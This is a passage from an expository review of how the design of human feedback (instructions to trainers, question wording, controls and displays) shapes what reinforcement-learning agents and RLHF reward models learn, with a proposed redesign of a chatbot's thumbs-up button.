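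Regret lessons led to better learned rewards, but partial-return lessons led to worse ones, even though people followed them well. The likely reason is that rewards learned this way contain an arbitrary constant. Comparisons in which one clip ends early help determine that constant, and this experiment had few suitable ones. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the goal early, the learned rewards improved.

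The algorithm that assumed partial return did learn good driving from people taught regret, as earlier work by Knox and colleagues would suggest. So in this case, people who answered the way the algorithm assumed gave it less useful data than people who answered differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better rewards, but they mark this case as a failure in their results table.

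### Taking the lesson to a new task

A developer can't teach trainers to calculate the right answer for a task whose true reward is unknown. Trainers would have to learn on a practice task with known rewards and then apply the lesson to the real one. To test whether people could do this, the researchers taught new groups of ten using the van game, then had them judge a spaceship flying to Earth through asteroid fields and space junk. The spaceship game looked different and had different rewards.

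Partial-return lessons carried over well to a second game, but regret lessons had no measurable effect on people's choices there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Those who had learned regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, but their average difficulty was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). A simpler explanation is that regret is hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game. Calculating partial return only requires adding up the points in a clip, but judging regret requires knowing the best possible route from wherever the spaceship ends up. In keeping with this, people rated their ability to work out the regret score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return.

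There was also less room for improvement, since 73 per cent of the control group's choices already matched regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which people seem to do naturally, instead of by arithmetic, but they haven't tested this.

### Changing only the question

The lessons in these experiments roughly doubled the time each person needed to label 50 pairs, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried changing only the question. Each group had nine people, and the control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

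Asking about immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return. The shift was about half as large as with the lessons, but changing the question took no extra effort. Asking about decision-making made little difference, perhaps because people who see "Which path do you prefer?" already tend to judge the decisions.

The researchers then added tunnels with random exits, which separate regret from the change in expected return. Ten people judged which path showed better decision-making. Another ten saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This wording was supposed to make them consider the van's final position as well as the points it had collected.

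Neither question moved people significantly towards the intended reading, and the second moved them significantly towards regret instead. Perhaps "to start with" made people think about which route they would choose at the start. The researchers had chosen the questions for the game without tunnels by voting among themselves, and a group of experts may not notice that a phrase has another natural meaning. Before using a new question, a developer could test it on a game like this one, where different readings favour different clips, so the answers show which reading people used.

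### How strong the evidence is

In three rows of the table, the learned reward improved even though people's choices hadn't clearly changed. The new instructions might have improved the few choices that mattered most to the algorithm. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the researchers judged it by comparing curves and didn't test whether the differences were significant. So there is stronger evidence that instructions change people's choices than that they improve what the algorithm learns.

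Even the first kind of evidence comes mostly from groups of nine or ten people. Each person made 50 choices, and the significance tests treated every choice as a separate observation, so one person with an unusual habit could affect a tenth of a group's data. The first experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it had about 40 people in each group, but it is the one developers can't copy.

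The researchers also excluded people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention: 19 of 49 in the first experiment with lessons and 33 of 60 in the first experiment with different questions. In the lessons experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret lessons may have helped people understand the game, but the uneven exclusions also mean that the researchers compared nearly everyone who had those lessons with about half of the control group.

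The most important limitation is that everyone had learned the true reward beforehand. Someone comparing two clips of a robot doing a backflip has no list of points to add up. She has to decide for herself how much a clean landing matters, even if she is told to consider only immediate outcomes. Knowing more about machine learning might not help either, since it made no significant difference to how well a robot learned to play Set from people's scores.

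### The objection that this manipulates trainers

If people naturally judge decisions but an algorithm assumes they add up points, retraining the people may seem wrong. They are supposed to be teaching the machine what they want, but the developer is changing their answers to suit its software.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. Suppose one person thinks coins are worth a detour and another doesn't. Both can follow an instruction to choose the path with the better immediate outcome, and they will still disagree about some of the paths. The instruction tells them how to compare paths, not what to value. A guideline that slurs are always harmful does tell raters what to value, so a rater who disagrees can follow it only by hiding her view.

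This distinction is useful, but the experiments can't show that people's preferences stayed the same, because the researchers gave everyone the same list of points instead of using people's own values. A better test would let people decide what coins and detours are worth to them, teach half of them one of the readings, and then ask everyone for those values again. If the lessons changed only how people express their preferences, the two halves should still give similar values.

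Some participants seem to have given answers they didn't fully agree with. After the first set of lessons, the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path scoring higher on the measure they had been taught was the better one. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught regret averaged 6.3 and people taught partial return only 4.2. The partial-return group mostly followed the rule anyway. They knew they were applying a rule, so this isn't necessarily manipulation, but it would be misleading to call their answers preferences.

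A reworded question is harder to defend on these grounds, because the people answering don't know the wording is meant to push them towards a particular reading. But no wording is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" produced choices that fitted regret much better than partial return, although the researchers chose it to avoid influencing people. A developer can at least tell trainers what the question is meant to measure, and keep the wording with the data so that nobody later mistakes judgements of immediate outcomes for overall preferences.

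The claim that a question's wording leaves raters' preferences untouched is weakest when raters form those preferences on the spot, because the wording may then help create them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves say that judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey responses than as observations of stable preferences. That is a good reason to word the question carefully, but it also makes the claim harder to defend.

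Developers could avoid much of the problem by using an algorithm that assumes people's preferences follow regret, since their choices already fit that model fairly well. The researchers point out that partial return is simpler to use and that no preference model describes everyone. They also suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. With a lottery, for example, judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. If each answer were labelled with the question it addressed, an algorithm could learn both facts.

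## Controls and displays that show what the learner does with feedback

Lessons and new wording change what trainers know before they give feedback. A designer can also give different meanings different buttons, or show trainers what their feedback has just done. How much this adds depends partly on what trainers can already work out by watching the learner.

### What people infer from watching

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed people videos of programs learning and asked them what was happening. The viewers couldn't give feedback, so they didn't influence the learning they saw. In the first experiment, nine people watched a Q-learner find its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. In the second, 34 people watched two robots at the beginning, middle and end of their training. One, a cleaning robot run by the same kind of Q-learner, had to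 clean up dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medication across a table.

People's estimates of how well each robot had learned its task rose from video to video and closely followed the rewards it was earning.

Some of their explanations of how the robots learned were wrong, though. One viewer thought the robot had split its surroundings into four quadrants and was learning where the obstacles were in each. The cleaning robot's Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, and adjusts one number at a time. A trainer who believed the quadrant explanation might expect one press near a vase to make the robot careful in that whole part of the room, but the press would change the value of only one move.

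Another viewer thought the learner on the lake was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards included nothing for safety. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so even a learner rewarded only for reaching the exit will look careful. But a trainer who thinks it values safety may see no need to discourage a risky shortcut.

When the researchers asked how the robots learned, 81 comments mentioned feedback or practice, which is roughly right. Another 59 mentioned trial and error, and 27 credited the robots with some kind of reasoning. But the researchers had just given everyone a simple introduction to reinforcement learning and told them what each robot earned rewards for, so an ordinary user would probably do worse. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the explanations by topic but didn't mark them right or wrong, so the experiments show what kinds of mistakes people make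 but not how often.

Even without help from the interface, trainers can probably see that a learner is improving, but they have more trouble seeing what a particular press changed.

### Guidance, undo and gaze

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed treating teaching as a partnership, in which the learner uses gaze, gesture and hesitation to show the trainer its state. They made three changes to Sophie, the virtual robot that learned to bake a cake. Sophie's trainers had used the reward control to point to the next object as well as to judge the last action.

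One change added a separate guidance channel that let the trainer recommend what to do next, and Sophie favoured actions that fitted the recommendation. Before this, a trainer who used the reward control to hint that Sophie should pick up the bowl was rewarding whatever Sophie had just done. The trainer could now send a guidance message to get Sophie to pick up the bowl, then reward that action.

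Thomaz and colleagues reported that guidance significantly improved several measures of learning. According to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarised the researchers' later article *Teachable robots*, it cut the number of actions Sophie needed to learn the task by 39 per cent. But guidance both kept hints from rewarding the wrong action and told Sophie what to do, which is more informative than feedback on what it has done. To separate these effects, researchers could give some trainers a guidance control that has no effect on Sophie. If Sophie still learned faster than with the reward control alone, misdirected rewards must have been slowing it down.

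The second change to the game made Sophie respond to a negative message by undoing its last action where it could. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is partly about what the robot did and partly about what it should do next.

After a message of −1, a standard Q-learner only lowers the value of the action, here from 0 to −0.3, and carries on from the state the mistake left it in. It may not face the same choice again for a long time, so the trainer sees no effect. If Sophie instead puts back the spoon it has just picked up, it returns to the earlier choice straight away. The other actions there still have a value of 0, so it tries one of them, and the trainer sees that the message got through. This doesn't work for mistakes Sophie can't undo, such as mixing the eggs.

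The third change was to Sophie's gaze. Before acting, Sophie looked at the objects it might use next, which showed the trainer when it was undecided. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) summarises the result: people gave less redundant guidance, but Sophie didn't learn any better than with guidance alone. The gaze is still useful because the trainer gets the same result with less work.

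Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), which has the same title as the earlier paper, reports that all three changes helped, based on follow-up studies with 200 people. The evidence is strongest for guidance, which helped the robot learn faster. Guidance may also be more pleasant to give. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that people find it less frustrating to tell a learner which action to take, because they see the effect at once.

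### Showing uncertainty or performance

Li and colleagues tested two displays on people who were training a program called TAMER to play Tetris. TAMER predicts how much its trainer will approve of each move. They recruited 70 people over the internet, let them train their programs as often as they liked for a week, and analysed data from the 51 who took part properly. Sixteen of the 51 saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and 19 saw the game and a similar chart of how uncertain the program was about each move.

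| | No display | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, compared with no display | 1 | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |
| Time spent training, compared with no display | 1 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both displays clearly increased the amount of feedback, but their effect on learning is much less certain. The program cleared about a third more lines with the performance display than with the ordinary interface, and about a third fewer with the uncertainty display, but either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing performance improved the program's play and showing uncertainty made it worse. In their data, nearly four times as much feedback produced no detectable improvement.

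The way the researchers calculated uncertainty helps explain why. For each move, the program found the three most similar situations in which it had already received feedback, and combined their distances from the current one:

uncertainty = 0.55 × nearest + 0.3 × second nearest + 0.15 × third nearest

Suppose these distances are 10, 20 and 40, which gives an uncertainty of 17.5. If the trainer now presses a key, the current situation becomes one that has received feedback, at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6, whether she presses "good" or "bad". The chart therefore measured how widely the trainer had spread her feedback, but a trainer could easily mistake this for how much the program had learned.

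Li and colleagues suspect that some trainers pressed keys just to lower the bars. To test this, they added random presses to the recorded feedback of people who had seen no display, on some of the moves those people had left unjudged. With random presses on a quarter of these moves, the program's final play and average uncertainty came close to those of the real uncertainty group. This shows that random pressing could explain the group's results, but the researchers tried several proportions and picked the one that fitted best. Even so, a quarter overestimated the uncertainty later in training, when a half fitted better.

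People with the uncertainty display responded to a wider range of board positions than the others, and those who kept their feedback more focused trained better players. Among people using this display, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse players (r = −0.73), perhaps because they most wanted to reduce the program's uncertainty. But the researchers calculated 24 correlations, so this one may be a coincidence.

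To raise the performance bars, a trainer has to teach the program to play well, so this display at least pointed people towards the right goal. But it needs a score that the computer can calculate, such as lines cleared. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be to show raters some of the model's answers from before and after it was trained on their choices.

### Buttons, scores, comparisons and corrections

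Designers also choose what form the feedback takes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes feedback along nine dimensions. Three concern the person giving feedback: what she intends, whether she gives it deliberately, and whether she volunteers it or answers a request. Three concern what the feedback is about: whether she judges one behaviour or compares several, whether she responds to a whole example or one feature of it, and whether she responds to something she saw or imagined. The last three are how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many options she chooses from, and whether the learner has any other source of reward.

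The common forms of feedback leave different things out:

| Form | What it tells the learner | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad button | Whether the behaviour was good | How good it was, and what would have been better |
| Score | How good it was | Whether two people's 6 means the same thing |
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours was better | Whether either was any good |
| Correction | What the learner should have done | How much the mistake mattered |

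The framework describes interfaces but doesn't test which form of feedback works best. Some of the same researchers built RLHF-Blender, software that lets experimenters offer people several forms of feedback in one interface and compare those forms.

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to judge 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without saying they were repeats. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and half gave it a score from 0 to 10. Both groups took about the same time.

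People who used the buttons gave a clip the same verdict both times in 76.3 per cent of cases. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number 25.2 per cent of the time, but were within two points 77.7 per cent of the time. Two random scores would be that close about 40 per cent of the time, while two random button presses would match half the time, though people who use only part of the scale would match more often by chance. So scores weren't obviously less reliable, but they did drift more. After correction for the number of tests, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores used significantly different ones the second time, compared with 15 of the 45 who used the buttons.

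Scores also varied more from person to person, and how the learner handled this variation mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER program on each worker's feedback. The simplest version subtracted 5 from every score, so that low scores became negative. If someone gives 6 for a bad move and 9 for a good one, TAMER receives +1 and +4. If it initially predicts 0 for moves that nobody has judged, it rates the bad move above a good one it hasn't tried yet.

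The researchers' alternative, a filter called STEADY, compares each score with the same person's other scores. It sorts them into a high group and a low group that are as far apart as possible, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. The 6 then counts as criticism. On a task where the best possible result was 14, programs trained on filtered scores earned about 4.2 points more per attempt than those trained on button presses. Programs trained on unfiltered scores did slightly worse than those trained on button presses, so the extra detail in a score helped only when the program allowed for how each person used the scale. However, if a trainer gave only 9s and 10s because the robot was doing everything right, the filter would treat some of her praise as criticism.

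Evidence on comparisons is mixed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people comparing two robot behaviours used a slider to show how much they preferred one, and the robot learned significantly better than when people only chose between the two. Users found choosing slightly easier and didn't think the slider let them express more. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that rating single behaviours could produce better learning than comparing them, and that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating. But too few or too many rating levels could make the results worse. No form of feedback is best for every task, so a designer would have to test the options on the task at hand.

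### Robot mistakes change the kind of feedback people give

Most interfaces offer the same control whether the learner succeeds or fails. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people want to respond to success and failure in the same way. Participants watched six 20-second videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. After each video, participants marked the part they wanted to comment on and gave at least one piece of feedback.

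Thirty-two people marked part of a video of a robot, and could either call that part good or bad or tell the robot how to move, for example "move left" or "close gripper". After a success they mostly rated the part, and after a mistake they more often gave an instruction. They also marked a shorter part of the video when the robot had made a mistake, and spent longer on their feedback. The worse they thought the mistake was, the shorter the part they marked. Another 30 people typed comments in their own words. They also wrote more about mistakes and marked somewhat shorter parts, but these effects were weaker, and they spent no longer on mistakes than on successes.

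An interface with one good/bad button for the whole video would lose much of this. Suppose the robot takes 20 actions and the trainer objects to two. If the program applies her "bad" to all 20, it punishes 18 actions she had no complaint about.

People's choice of control can also show what they think went wrong, so a program that ignored it would lose useful information. Participants used the good/bad option more for the dishwasher pods than for the other mistakes. One explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", and that a series of instructions would be a poor way to teach it. Typed comments gave people more freedom, but many people pointed out the mistake without saying how to fix it.

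The robot in these videos was prerecorded, so the experiment shows what people want to say but not whether a robot would learn more from it.

### A thumbs-up button, redesigned

The following redesign is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It replaces the single thumbs-up button with four controls for the chatbot user who asked about a quarrel with her sister.

| Control | What the user means | What the system does | What the user sees next |
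|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound advice" | This answer would help someone with my problem | Uses the verdict to train the reward model | A note that her rating will help train later versions and won't change this chat |
| "Thanks" | I'm grateful, or I feel better | Nothing | A brief acknowledgement |
| "Keep this style for me" | I like being spoken to this way | Saves a setting for this user only | The saved setting, with a button to delete it |
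| "Change this" | The part I've marked should be different | Rewrites the answer and, if she prefers the new version, trains the reward model on that choice | The old and new versions side by side |

If the user doesn't press a button, the system learns nothing from that. As Metz and colleagues point out, people who volunteer a rating tend to have a strong opinion, so the developer could also ask a random sample of users whether the advice was sound.

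To see what the separate buttons could achieve, suppose the developer shows a flattering answer to 1,000 users and a candid one to another 1,000. These numbers are invented:

| Reason for pressing thumbs-up | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 40 | 50 |
| Any other reason | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

With one button, the flattering answer wins by 100 presses to 60. If everyone uses the new controls as intended, the candid answer wins by 50 to 40. But if more than a fifth of the people with other reasons press "Sound advice" anyway, the flattering answer wins again. At exactly a fifth, the two answers tie at 52 presses each.

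Researchers have tested some of these ideas separately, mostly with robots. Sophie learned faster when guidance had its own channel, which supports giving different messages different controls. Huang and colleagues found that people often prefer to give an instruction when something goes wrong, and that they want to say which part they mean, so "Change this" fits what people try to do. Sophie's trainers could also see it act on a correction at once, just as the user here sees the new version appear.

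The "Thanks" button and the notes that users see after pressing a button are untested. The explanation is short and appears right after the press because most people skip notices about AI training. Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to show a running count of how much the user has taught the system, since people might press buttons to raise the count. The labels also need testing, because a small change in a question's wording can change what people judge.

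A developer could check whether people use the controls as intended by giving the four buttons to some users and the single thumbs-up to others, then asking a sample of each group, right after they press a button, what they meant. If many users who pressed "Sound advice" meant "thanks", replacing the thumbs-up with four buttons would not have removed the ambiguity.
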